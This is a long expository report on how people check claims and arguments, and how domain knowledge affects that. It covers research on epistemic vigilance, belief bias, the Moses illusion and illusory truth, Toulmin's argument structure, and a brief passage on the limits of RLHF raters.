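# Domain knowledge and the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones

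## How do people check what they are told?

Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, who are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. Psychologists call the mental processes people use to guard against misinformation from others epistemic vigilance. Some of these processes assess the speaker, while others assess the message, mostly by comparing it with what the hearer already believes. This comparison is harder when the hearer knows little about the subject, because she has little to compare the message with.

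A reader who knows no Egyptology may look for mistakes in *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky argued that historians had misdated ancient Egypt by several centuries, and find none. The book is fluent and full of evidence, and reading it would feel the same to her whether it contained no mistakes or dozens that an Egyptologist would spot at once. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls being such a reader when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Arguments that contradict one another cannot all be right, so on this subject his sense of having found nothing wrong was close to worthless as evidence.

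### Judging the speaker and judging the message

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard account of how people check what they hear. It distinguishes source vigilance, which means judging a message by who sends it, from content vigilance, which means judging it by what it says, whoever sends it.

For Sperber and colleagues, a speaker deserves belief if she is competent (she has real information) and benevolent (she intends to share it). Both qualities vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, people can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

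Adults seem to be good at taking an adviser's motives into account. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two online experiments, with 626 and 555 participants. In the first, people read about a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner who recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The larger the bonus, the less people believed the card was good, but the effect was weaker when they thought the adviser cared about them. Scenarios about houses and prescriptions gave similar results.

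The hearer can do all this without knowing anything about credit cards, but she needs to know something about the adviser. Hearers often rely on very little information about a speaker. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so people evidently form these impressions quickly, whether or not they are accurate. They also report that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training.

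Distrusting a speaker can also make people examine the message more carefully. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez, who gave people short logical arguments and attributed them either to a respected member of the community or to a corrupt local politician. People were better at noticing that a conclusion did not follow when the argument was attributed to the politician. When the conclusion did follow, the source made no significant difference. But people could judge those arguments without outside knowledge. Judging Velikovsky requires such knowledge, so a distrustful reader gains much less from reading him more closely.

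People can judge some messages without considering who sent them. Sperber and colleagues list tautologies, logical proofs and truisms, which a hearer can believe even from a liar, and contradictions and blatant falsehoods, which she can reject even from a friend. They add a few odd cases in which the act of speaking shows whether the claim is true, such as a person saying aloud that he is mute. The list is short, and some items on it still depend on what the hearer knows. She recognizes a truism only if she shares the relevant common knowledge, and a proof convinces her only if she can follow it.

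For everything else, they hold that a hearer must assess new information against background beliefs, which are themselves open to revision. The rest of the subject depends on this premise. If it is right, a hearer exercising content vigilance can test a claim only against what she already believes, some of which may be false.

### How a clash arises

Sperber and colleagues call the main mechanism coherence checking, and they base their account of it on ordinary comprehension. The words of a sentence seldom determine what a speaker means, so a hearer has to bring related beliefs to mind to interpret it. She can bring to mind only a very small part of what she knows, the part closely connected with the sentence.

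She then draws inferences from the new sentence and her active beliefs. These may give her a new conclusion, change her confidence in an existing belief, or produce a contradiction. A contradiction gives her a reason to stop and assess what she has heard. This process takes little extra effort because she had already activated those beliefs to understand the sentence, but the authors acknowledge that it is imperfect.

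When a listener is told something that contradicts what she believes, her response depends on how firmly she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the old belief. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, she dismisses him. If Gil, who looks about 22, tells her that he is 29, she corrects her guess, since he should know and she was never very sure. The interesting cases are those where she has some confidence in both the speaker and her old belief.

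In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is only 22. The two claims are logically compatible, but together they conflict with your belief that becoming a doctor takes so many years of study that hardly anyone manages it by 22. You hold that belief more firmly than either of the others and are unlikely to give it up, so you become less confident either in Lucy or that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect hearers to make the smallest revision that restores coherence, though working out which one that is may take some conscious thought.

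A hearer who has no idea how long medical training takes would still understand Lucy. But when she recalled what she believes about Gil, doctors and people of 22, she would not infer a contradiction. She would therefore add Gil's age to what she believes about him, and be left with a false belief about either his age or his job.

She processed the claim as a vigilant hearer does and lacked only a fact about medical schools, so it would be wrong to call her careless. According to Sperber and colleagues, understanding a speaker involves tentatively trusting them, which leads to acceptance if a vigilant hearer finds no reason for doubt. She found none, and she would have had the same experience if Lucy had said that Gil was 32.

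A hearer can also go wrong by holding a false belief. Someone convinced that nobody qualifies as a doctor before 35 will find that the true report that Gil is a doctor of 29 conflicts with this belief, and may think less of Lucy for making it. Or a hearer may know how long the training takes but not think of it at the right moment. The next section covers experiments on this kind of lapse in readers.

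Reviewing earlier work, Guigon, Geay and Charpentier (2026) write in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* that people often misjudge how much they understand, and confuse superficial knowledge, or mere access to information, with a real grasp of the subject. People who make that mistake won't discount their own judgment when they are out of their depth. If a claim doesn't clash with anything they know, they will take that as a sign that it is fine.

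Sperber and colleagues describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative, and the tight link between comprehension and checking is a theoretical proposal. Grodniewicz raises a philosophical objection in *Effective filtering*, arguing that filtering during or just after comprehension does not prevent a particular hearer on a particular occasion from forming a belief based on false testimony. This objection concerns how well the filter works in real time, and one could accept it while still agreeing that what the filter catches depends on what the hearer believes. That dependence on background beliefs is better supported. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments finding that people are more likely to reject information the more it conflicts with their prior beliefs.

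### What an argument is supposed to add

If people accepted only what fitted their existing beliefs, nobody could teach them anything surprising. A speaker who expects doubt can establish her authority, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor, or she can give an argument. As Mercier and Sperber describe it in *Why do humans reason?*, she offers premises that the hearer already believes or will accept on trust, and shows that accepting the conclusion is more coherent than holding those premises and rejecting it. The demand for coherence that made the hearer doubt the claim is then a reason to accept it.

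Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with gossip. Andy remarks that Steve does not seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but Andy would disagree if she simply said so. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself, and if not, he will probably take her word for them. The visits make it quite likely that Steve has a girlfriend there, given what Andy knows about why a single man might keep travelling to the same city.

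Barbara never states that last piece of knowledge. She relies on Andy to supply it, which he can do because the subject is ordinary life. Mercier and Sperber hold that all arguments, however complex, ultimately rest on intuitive judgments that a given conclusion follows from given premises. Most adults have decent intuitions about Steve's travels. But someone new to Egyptian history may have no intuition, or a misleading one, about whether a run of royal names in an Egyptian document supports a particular date.

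Mercier and Sperber review a good deal of evidence that people judge arguments competently. In a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive final exam, and the strong arguments persuaded those who would have to sit it much more than the weak ones did. On the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule, about 10 per cent of people working alone give the right answer. In one set of experiments, groups reached 80 per cent, and transcripts show that most members changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong.

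These results are encouraging about reasoning, but students know a fair amount about exams, and the selection task needs no outside knowledge. Mercier and colleagues make a similar point about their earlier experiments on the spread of arguments. Those arguments rested on the premises of a reasoning problem, which all participants accepted, so nobody had to trust anyone else. But nearly every belief of practical importance, they write, requires some trust, for example that the scientists who studied a vaccine did not falsify their data. Someone who hears an argument on an unfamiliar subject therefore has to judge the source to decide whether to accept the premises. If she cannot judge the steps either, she relies on the source for the whole argument.

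### Open vigilance

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 account, later renamed it "open vigilance", though he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea was the same. He chose "open" to stress that checking makes people more receptive, since someone who can weed out bad information can safely listen to more of what others say. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he compares humans with omnivores, which will try almost any food and so have to be more careful about what they eat than koalas do.

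Mercier divides vigilance toward the content of a message into plausibility checking and reasoning. In plausibility checking, which he regards as the most basic mechanism of all, people compare a message with what they already believe. If someone tells him there is an elephant in his backyard, he has to picture it to understand the sentence, and the picture conflicts with most of what he knows about elephants and backyards. In reasoning, people evaluate arguments, which can lead them to accept something that at first seemed implausible. The journalist Harkness (2020) summarises the order by saying that we first test whether a claim fits with how the world works and, where that test fails us, ask whether the argument seems sound. The other way people come to accept a claim that at first seemed implausible is by trusting the speaker, which belongs to source vigilance.

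Favouring one's own beliefs in this way can be sensible. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* argues that our perception evolved to give us reliable information, whereas other people have their own incentives. So, other things equal, when a message conflicts with a prior belief, the message is more likely to be wrong than the belief.

Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, holds that these mechanisms make people largely immune to mass persuasion, and that attempts to persuade large groups nearly always fail. He may well be right about advertising and propaganda, which usually concern matters on which people already have views. It is less clear how far his conclusion extends to subjects on which they have none, because the mechanisms he describes protect people against messages that conflict with what they already believe. In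 the interview he agreed that people keep their beliefs when a conflicting claim comes from a source they do not trust and they do not feel qualified to judge the argument. A hearer who finds the claim unobjectionable does not consider whether she is qualified to judge it.

### Plausible, valid and sound

Several different properties can make an argument look good, and it helps to keep them apart.

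A claim is *plausible* to someone if it fits their background beliefs. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* lists several definitions, including the degree of fit between a scenario and prior knowledge. Some writers use the word more broadly, such as Guigon and colleagues, who also count how credible the source seems. In the narrower sense, which is more useful here, plausibility depends on the person as much as on the claim. For example, the claim that Gil is a doctor at 22 is implausible to you but plausible to a hearer who knows nothing about medical schools.

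An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All doctors are over forty; Gil is a doctor; so Gil is over forty" is valid, although its first premise is obviously false. Validity does not depend on who hears the argument, and one can check it here without knowing anything about doctors. But people find it hard to keep validity separate from plausibility. Psychologists call this belief bias, and *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* sets out the competing theories of it. According to one, the selective scrutiny account, people accept arguments with believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only when they doubt the conclusion.

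An argument is *sound* if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Logicians usually reserve the word for valid arguments, but most arguments about medicine, history or economics make their conclusions likely without guaranteeing them, and this report calls the good ones sound too. The argument "Gil is 22 and works on a hospital ward in a white coat, so he is probably a doctor" is poor even if both premises are true, because at 22 he is much more likely to be a student or a technician. A hearer who doesn't know roughly when doctors qualify will miss this. She finds the premises believable, the conclusion plausible and the step between them natural, so she can judge whether the argument is plausible but not whether it is sound.

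### Raters

The same limit applies to people who judge the answers of AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of training these systems to give answers that people approve of. Raters, who are people or models standing in for them, compare or score a system's answers. Developers typically train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the system so that its answers earn higher predicted approval. The method can favour true answers over false ones only as far as the raters' judgments do. A rater who reads an answer about tax law or organic chemistry without knowing the subject is much like the hearer who does not know how long doctors train. A false statement may conflict with nothing she believes, and she may score it the same as a true one, or higher if it is better written. Her score then helps train a system that many other people will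 consult, often on subjects that they cannot check either.

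## How does background knowledge enter the check, and when does it fail to?

Psychologists disagree about when people compare what they hear with what they know. According to Sperber and colleagues, people do this while still working out what a sentence means. A rival view is that people believe a sentence as soon as they understand it and check it afterwards, if at all. The experiments on this question are useful here because people knew nothing about the claims in some of them and a great deal about the claims in others.

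### Believing first

Descartes thought that a person could hold an idea in mind before judging whether it was true. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea meant accepting it, and that rejecting it took a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two libraries. In the Cartesian library, the librarian reads each new book and puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one the librarian hasn't read yet. In the Spinozan library, only fiction gets a tag. This saves work, but anyone who finds a new novel before the librarian has tagged it will take it for nonfiction.

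A person's final judgement doesn't show whether she believed a statement before she had checked it, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted the checking. They told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words, and showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was made up. The word "true" or "false" then usually appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded a moment later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible.

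In a later test, students correctly identified true sentences about equally often whether they had been interrupted (58 per cent) or not (55 per cent). For false sentences, interruption reduced the figure from 55 per cent to 35 per cent. Interrupted students were more likely to remember false sentences as true, but no more likely to remember true sentences as false.

In a second experiment, students saw smiling faces instead of sentences and were told whether each man was really happy or faking it. Interruption again reduced correct answers only for the fake smiles, from 65 per cent to 35 per cent. This happened even when students knew a smile was fake before they saw it. The experiments were small, and the second had usable data from only 18 people.

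Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, found that the effect could carry over into decisions. Participants read crime reports in which text colour marked some statements as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch a moving string of digits for the number 5. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007), these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. The other readers' averages were 6.03 and 7.03 years.

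Gilbert and colleagues deliberately used material that students could not have known anything about, such as twyrins and an invented defendant, so that they would rely only on the words "true" and "false". The results therefore apply most directly to people who have no relevant beliefs and rely on someone else to tell them what is true.

Sperber and colleagues add that the students had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. But learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests many things about Patrick. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements of this kind and did not find automatic acceptance.

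### What firm knowledge changes

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. They first asked 12 students to judge 288 simple statements and rate how sure they were. From these they got statements on which nearly everyone was confidently right, such as "Perfume contains scents" (true) and "Soft soap is edible" (false), and statements on which students were unsure and split about evenly, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" (true) and "Toothpaste contains sulphur" (false).

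Another 36 students then saw a mixture of these statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false", with a tone to distract them on half the trials. For false statements about which students knew little, the tone reduced correct answers in the later test from 55 per cent to 45 per cent, much as Gilbert would have predicted. For false statements that contradicted something they knew well, students answered 83 per cent correctly without the tone and 79 per cent with it. This difference was close to statistically significant but fell short, and with so few students one can't rule out a small effect. The tone did not affect answers about true statements of either kind.

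A second experiment, with 38 students, used only statements on familiar topics and did not label them true or false. The researchers asked some students to remember whether each statement was true and others just to memorise the statements. Accuracy was 82 per cent with or without distraction, and the instruction made no difference. Students seemed to check the statements even when they had no reason to.

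Better evidence for this comes from an interference task modelled on the Stroop test. In the original test, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slow when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading it. Richter and colleagues reasoned that if people also can't help noticing when a sentence is false, noticing it should make it harder to answer "yes" to an unrelated question.

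In one experiment, 32 students read three-word sentences, one word at a time, and judged whether a particular word was spelled correctly. In the trials that mattered, it was always the last word, which made the sentence true or false. The task didn't depend on whether the sentence was true, yet students took an average of 893 milliseconds to say "yes" to a correctly spelled word that completed a false sentence, compared with 744 milliseconds when the sentence was true. For misspelled words, where the right answer was "no", the difference was only 46 milliseconds.

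When the researchers presented the words faster to another 37 students, they found interference in both directions. Students were slower to say "yes" than "no" after false sentences (912 against 790 milliseconds), and slower to say "no" than "yes" after true ones (758 against 697). A standard measure of how closely words are associated, as "perfume" and "scents" are, showed no systematic difference between the true and false sentences, and the result held when the researchers took this measure into account.

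Isberner and Richter later found the same kind of interference with words that were plausible or implausible in their context. People judged spelling in one experiment and colour, which has nothing to do with language, in the other. Readers could not ignore the implausibility even though noticing it made them worse at the task.

People can check a claim very quickly and without intending to, provided they have firm, relevant knowledge. The reaction-time results in Richter's study come entirely from statements about which readers had such knowledge. Sentences on less familiar matters appeared only as filler, so the task did not measure what happens when a reader's knowledge is weak. The evidence on that comes from the first experiment, in which students did little better than chance on unfamiliar false statements even though they had seen the answer on screen.

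This rapid checking also covers unstated assumptions, which is important for arguments. Richter and colleagues describe a study by Murray Singer in which people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on the bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. Afterwards they answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than people who had read a version in which the two events merely followed one another. To make sense of the story, they had evidently recalled a fact it never mentioned. A reader who did not know that water puts out fires could not have recalled this and would have accepted that the water made the fire hotter.

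### How much depends on the order

The Spinozan view still has defenders. Mandelbaum (2014) argued for it at length, against the common-sense view that we can listen to sentences announced as false without believing any of them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) set out the current version in their encyclopedia entry *Belief*. In this version, acceptance is automatic and can happen even when one is not paying attention, while rejection is optional and takes attention and working memory. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this extra rejection step by scanning people's brains during a version of the shell game, in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*.

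Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, agree that people have a mechanism for rejecting claims based on their background beliefs and the claim's source, but doubt that people use it very often. Because it takes effort, they expect it to operate mainly when someone thinks her beliefs are under attack. If she has no views on a subject, a claim about it doesn't threaten her beliefs, so on this account she would be especially likely to fail to reject it.

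Critics think that much of the original effect came from guessing. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that people lean towards "true" when they have to choose between true and false, but not when they can say they are undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016) found the same with distracted participants. Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. When their students wrongly thought they had seen a sentence before, they called it false more often than true (8 per cent against 3 per cent), whereas a habit of guessing "true" would produce the opposite pattern. The students also had a "no information" button, but it was for sentences that had appeared without a verdict, so students who remembered a verdict but were unsure which it was could not report their uncertainty.

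In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) ran a larger test with 208 people after registering their predictions. They showed each person 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking them as true or false and the rest unmarked. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should struggle to tell a claim marked true from an unmarked one, and so remember "true" badges less well than "false" ones. Nadarevic and Bell used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing and found that people remembered both about equally well. This counts against the Spinozan account of how memory stores truth, but Nadarevic and Bell did not distract anyone, so their study does not directly test what happens when people are interrupted.

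On balance, the strong Spinozan claim that people must believe whatever they understand looks doubtful. But whether belief comes before evaluation matters less for someone who lacks domain knowledge. Richter and colleagues say that their results do not refute Gilbert's model but limit it to cases where people have little firm knowledge to draw on. One of their examples is a layperson reading medical claims, such as that aspirin destroys tooth enamel. She may believe the claim at once, as Spinoza's account implies, or be able to suspend judgment, as Descartes's allows, but either way she lacks the knowledge to reject it by thinking about what it says.

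A reader who can't check a claim herself can consider who made it, and people do seem to fall back on this. In an experiment in *When does source information help?* (2020), readers rated statements as true more often when they came from a competent source. The effect was much larger for statements they were uncertain about than for ones they could recognize as true or false.

### Knowing better and not noticing

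Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though most who give this answer know that it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson reported in 1981 in *From words to meaning*. About four in five of their participants missed the error, although they had been warned that some questions would be flawed. Few people are fooled if the question mentions Nixon instead of Moses.

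Richter and colleagues found that readers automatically notice that soft soap is not edible. Readers probably miss the error about Moses because a check can use only the beliefs that a sentence brings to mind. Almost everything people associate with soap conflicts with eating it. But Moses, like Noah, is an old man in the Old Testament who receives instructions from God and whose story involves water, so he fits most of what the question brings to mind. Richter and Rapp, reviewing research on reading, write that people routinely detect inconsistencies provided that memory reactivates the relevant information. With the Moses question, memory often doesn't reactivate that information, and the reader moves on to the part she thinks she is being asked about.

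In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked biology and history graduate students questions that contained false assumptions, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students were better at catching errors in their own field than in the other one, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined.

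Repetition can also make people more likely to believe a false claim that they know enough to reject. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before, which they call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. A review of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put the average effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Most of that research used obscure trivia, and psychologists generally assumed that knowledge would protect people from the effect.

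Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) tested whether knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, which reports two experiments with 40 students each. The students read a set of statements, judged the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and then took a multiple-choice test of their knowledge. One of the false statements was that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Students rated false statements as more true if they had seen them before, even when they later chose the right answer on the test. Fazio and colleagues call this "knowledge neglect". They also compared two models of how students reached their judgments. In the model that fitted better, students sometimes relied on how easily they processed a statement, without consulting what they knew. Later modelling by other researchers has favoured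 an account in which people consult their knowledge first, so the order is unsettled.

The basic effect has been replicated, though it can be tiny. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition raised belief in statements at every level of plausibility. Lacassagne and colleagues (2022) showed 232 people absurd statements, such as that elephants weigh less than ants, five times each. People rated the repeated statements as very slightly less false than new ones, but only about half of the participants showed the effect and a minority showed the opposite. Porot and Mandelbaum take results like these as evidence that mere exposure causes belief, which seems too strong a reading when the participants still think that elephants are heavier than ants. The results do show that people can have knowledge, and easily retrieve it a few minutes later, without it fully controlling a judgment.

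Something similar happens when people read fiction. Wertgen and Richter (2020) cite several studies in which readers came across obvious errors in a story, such as a remark that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and then repeated them on a general knowledge test, even though in principle they knew the right answer.

### When the belief is false

Besides leading people to accept false claims, as in the failures so far, background knowledge can lead them to reject true ones when it contains a false belief. This happened to the hearer convinced that nobody qualifies as a doctor before 35. Similarly, someone who knows krypton only as Superman's home planet may be sure that it is not a noble gas. In the spelling test described above, "Krypton is a noble gas" would probably slow her "yes" response, just as "Soft soap is edible" slowed the participants' responses.

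Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) found some direct evidence of this. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, they repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible claims about the real world. With plausible claims, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, as in Gilbert's study. With implausible claims, they more often mistook true ones for false. It seems that when people forgot the verdict they had been given, they relied on their background beliefs instead. That would work well for most ordinary claims but badly for surprising true ones. The result comes from a short conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than a full report would.

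Even a recent, loosely held belief can have this effect. Abendroth and Richter (2021), in *Mere Plausibility Enhances Comprehension*, showed each of 54 university students one of two videos about a scientific debate over spider silk that was new to them. The videos gave the same facts but argued for opposite sides. The students then read two texts, one from each side. They found the text that agreed with their video more plausible and understood it better. The difference in plausibility statistically accounted for all of the difference in understanding.

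These students had formed an opinion only minutes earlier, more or less by chance, and it already determined which arguments they understood properly. If the video had taken the wrong side, they would have found the correct text implausible and only half understood it. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can therefore acquire a false standard from the first confident account she meets and judge later, better accounts by it. Repeated falsehoods could do the same harm, because a claim that starts to seem true through familiarity can become a background belief that people use to test other claims.

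### Rumours among people who know

These findings don't show that people filter badly in general. In laboratory studies of the Moses illusion, researchers look for questions that fool people, and participants have little at stake. Mercier, by contrast, points to rumours about matters that the people spreading them understand and care about.

Theodore Caplow, a sociologist who observed American soldiers in the Pacific during the Second World War, reported in *Rumors in War* (1947) that accurate rumours had preceded the official announcement of every major operation, change of station and important administrative change. He also found that the longest-lived rumours tended to be true. The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia have collected studies of workplace rumours on subjects such as dismissals, promotions and office closures. According to Mercier's summary, the share of accurate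 rumours in those studies was usually above 80 per cent and sometimes reached 100.

Background knowledge plausibly helps explain why soldiers and employees can judge rumours about their own units and workplaces. A soldier knows what supplies are arriving and what usually happens before a unit moves, so he can tell when a story about a new posting doesn't fit. Employees know which departments are losing money. They can also ask around, and they soon find out whether a rumour was right, so they learn which colleagues to ignore next time. Mercier contrasts these cases with the wild stories that often follow riots and disasters, when people pass on claims they have little means of judging.

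Researchers can only score rumours that someone remembered and that later proved clearly true or false, and people may more easily remember the ones that came true, which would inflate the figures. Caplow's account rests largely on what one observer could see and gives no figure comparable to the workplace percentages. More importantly, a high percentage of true rumours does not by itself show that anybody filtered them. If most workplace rumours start with a secretary who has seen the memo, they would be mostly accurate even if everyone who heard them believed every word. To measure the filtering, researchers would need to know how many false rumours people heard and declined to pass on, and how many true ones they rejected, but these studies seldom have that information. Even where people did filter rumours, some of the filtering will have been source vigilance, since people who work together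 know a lot about one another.

Still, the rumours are a fair illustration of when content vigilance should work well, and they help show what the readers in the experiments were missing.

### Three conditions

A plausibility check can catch a false claim only if the hearer holds a true belief that conflicts with it and that belief comes to mind when she needs it.

Richter and colleagues list slightly different conditions, saying that background knowledge must be accessible, certain and relevant for people to use it quickly. Their list rightly omits truth, because they are describing when people will reject a claim, and a reader rejects "Krypton is a noble gas" in the same way whether she is right or wrong about krypton. Truth becomes necessary when we ask whether she rejects the claims she should. Certainty is not among the three conditions here, but it still affects the outcome, since a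 hearer with only a faint idea of how long doctors train may abandon it as soon as Lucy tells her that Gil is 22.

The conditions can fail separately and need different remedies. Someone who doesn't notice that Moses has replaced Noah needs only a hint, because she already knows the story. Someone who has never heard the story has to learn it before a hint can help. The student who has learned the wrong view of spider silk is worse off in one respect, because the better text now seems implausible to her and she has to be persuaded to give up something she thinks she knows.

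## Which faults in an argument can be found without knowing the subject?

A hearer with no relevant beliefs can't judge whether a claim is plausible, but if she is given an argument for it, she can still check whether the argument's parts fit together. For example, someone who knows nothing about medicine can see that "this drug works because it is effective" gives no reason to think the drug works. If she could find most faults this way, her lack of domain knowledge would matter much less.

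### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of a typical argument. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the data are the facts she offers in support. The warrant is the rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim, and the backing is the evidence for that rule. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would not follow.

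In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (data), so he is presumably a British subject (claim). The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the backing is British nationality law. The rebuttal is that Harry may have since become an American.

Outside science, people often leave the warrant unstated, as von der Mühlen (2018) notes in *Fostering Students' Epistemic Competences when Dealing with Scientific Literature*. Barbara did this when she mentioned Steve's trips to New York and let Andy work out why they suggested a girlfriend. When the subject is unfamiliar, the hearer has to reconstruct a rule she may never have come across and then decide whether it is true.

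### Five arguments about Mr Lee

Suppose a doctor makes this argument. Mr Lee is 76 and has atrial fibrillation, which makes the heartbeat irregular. Trials show that anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, prevent many strokes in people like him. Nothing in his history makes bleeding especially likely. So he should probably take an anticoagulant.

This argument is sound. Mr Lee's age and diagnosis are the data, and the unstated warrant is that older people with atrial fibrillation should generally take anticoagulants. The trials are the backing, and the remark about bleeding deals with the most important rebuttal.

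It would be circular to argue that Mr Lee should take an anticoagulant because it is the right treatment for a man in his condition. A reader who has never heard of atrial fibrillation can see that the reason only restates the claim.

Now suppose the doctor says that Mr Lee should take an anticoagulant because these drugs restore a normal heartbeat in most people with atrial fibrillation. In fact, they do not affect the rhythm. If they did restore it, that would be a good reason to take them, so the step from premise to conclusion is fine. The fault is in the premise, which a novice cannot check. The conclusion is still correct, so a reader who knew the right treatment but not how it works might be especially likely to accept the false premise.

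In another version, tests have found that Mr Lee has frequent extra heartbeats, not atrial fibrillation, and the doctor concludes from his irregular pulse that he should take an anticoagulant. The data are true, but the argument needs the warrant that anyone with an irregular heartbeat should take one. That warrant is false, since extra beats are common and are not by themselves a reason to take anticoagulants. A careful novice can work out what the doctor is assuming, and may even wonder whether all irregular heartbeats are alike. But she would need some cardiology to find out, and without it this version looks much like the sound one.

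Finally, the doctor could give the sound argument but leave out the remark about bleeding, even though Mr Lee is in hospital with a bleed in his brain. Everything the doctor says would be true, but the treatment could kill Mr Lee. A cardiologist who read the argument wouldn't know about the bleed, but she would know to ask about bleeding. A novice could only ask whether the doctor had left anything out, and couldn't tell whether the answer was complete.

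The table adds a few other common faults.

| Fault | Can a careful novice catch it? | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Usually, unless technical synonyms hide it | The meaning of the words |
| Contradiction | Usually, if both statements are on the page | Attention |
| Conclusion much broader than the evidence | Often | A sense of how far a few cases can support a rule, and sometimes knowledge of how typical they are |
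| False choice between two options | Sometimes | Knowledge of what other options exist |
| False premise | Only if it conflicts with common knowledge | The relevant fact |
| Bad warrant | She can often state it but seldom judge it | Knowledge of how things in the field are connected |
| Decisive evidence left out | She can ask, but doesn't know what to ask for | Knowledge of what evidence there ought to be |

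Even the faults at the top of the table require some knowledge. A reader who doesn't know that a thrombus is a clot will not notice that "thrombi form because the blood clots" is circular. The faults at the bottom matter most for novices, and a later section covers how they affect the share of unsound arguments that people accept.

### Is the skill general?

Since the early 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about whether people can learn to evaluate arguments in general or only arguments about particular subjects.

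Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, holds that the same abilities are useful across subjects. Many informal logicians, who study arguments in ordinary language, agree. Blair and Johnson, two founders of informal logic, proposed standards that von der Mühlen summarises as accuracy, relevance and sufficiency. The premises should be true and bear on the conclusion, and there should be enough of them. The false claim about restoring Mr Lee's heartbeat fails on accuracy, the argument from extra beats on relevance, and the argument that omits his bleed on sufficiency. A historian could use the same standards to criticise an argument about Egyptian kings.

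There is also a practical case for this view. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a teaching handbook, points out that someone who has learned critical thinking only in economics or literature may not cope any better with an argument in a car repair shop. It compares general instruction to time on a golf practice tee, which prepares a player for any course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, experiments have found that teaching improves critical thinking, particularly when it includes dialogue and mentoring.

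The philosopher John McPeck thought that general courses of this kind were "both conceptually and practically empty", because thinking is always about something in particular. His strongest point is that people want to know whether an argument is sound, and they learn little about that by checking its logical form. The handbook replies that modern courses teach much more than logical form, which seems fair. But learning that evidence should be sufficient does not teach a student that a bleed in the brain rules out an anticoagulant. McPeck's objection still holds if it is about applying the standards these courses teach.

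Toulmin held that words such as "probably" and "cannot" have the same force in every field, but the grounds for using them differ. One backs the warrant about Harry by citing a law, and the warrant that a whale will be a mammal by citing a system of classification. A reader can therefore go wrong by expecting the wrong kind of backing. For example, a lawyer might be satisfied by a convincing account of how clots form in the heart, while a cardiologist would want to know whether patients who took the drug had fewer strokes.

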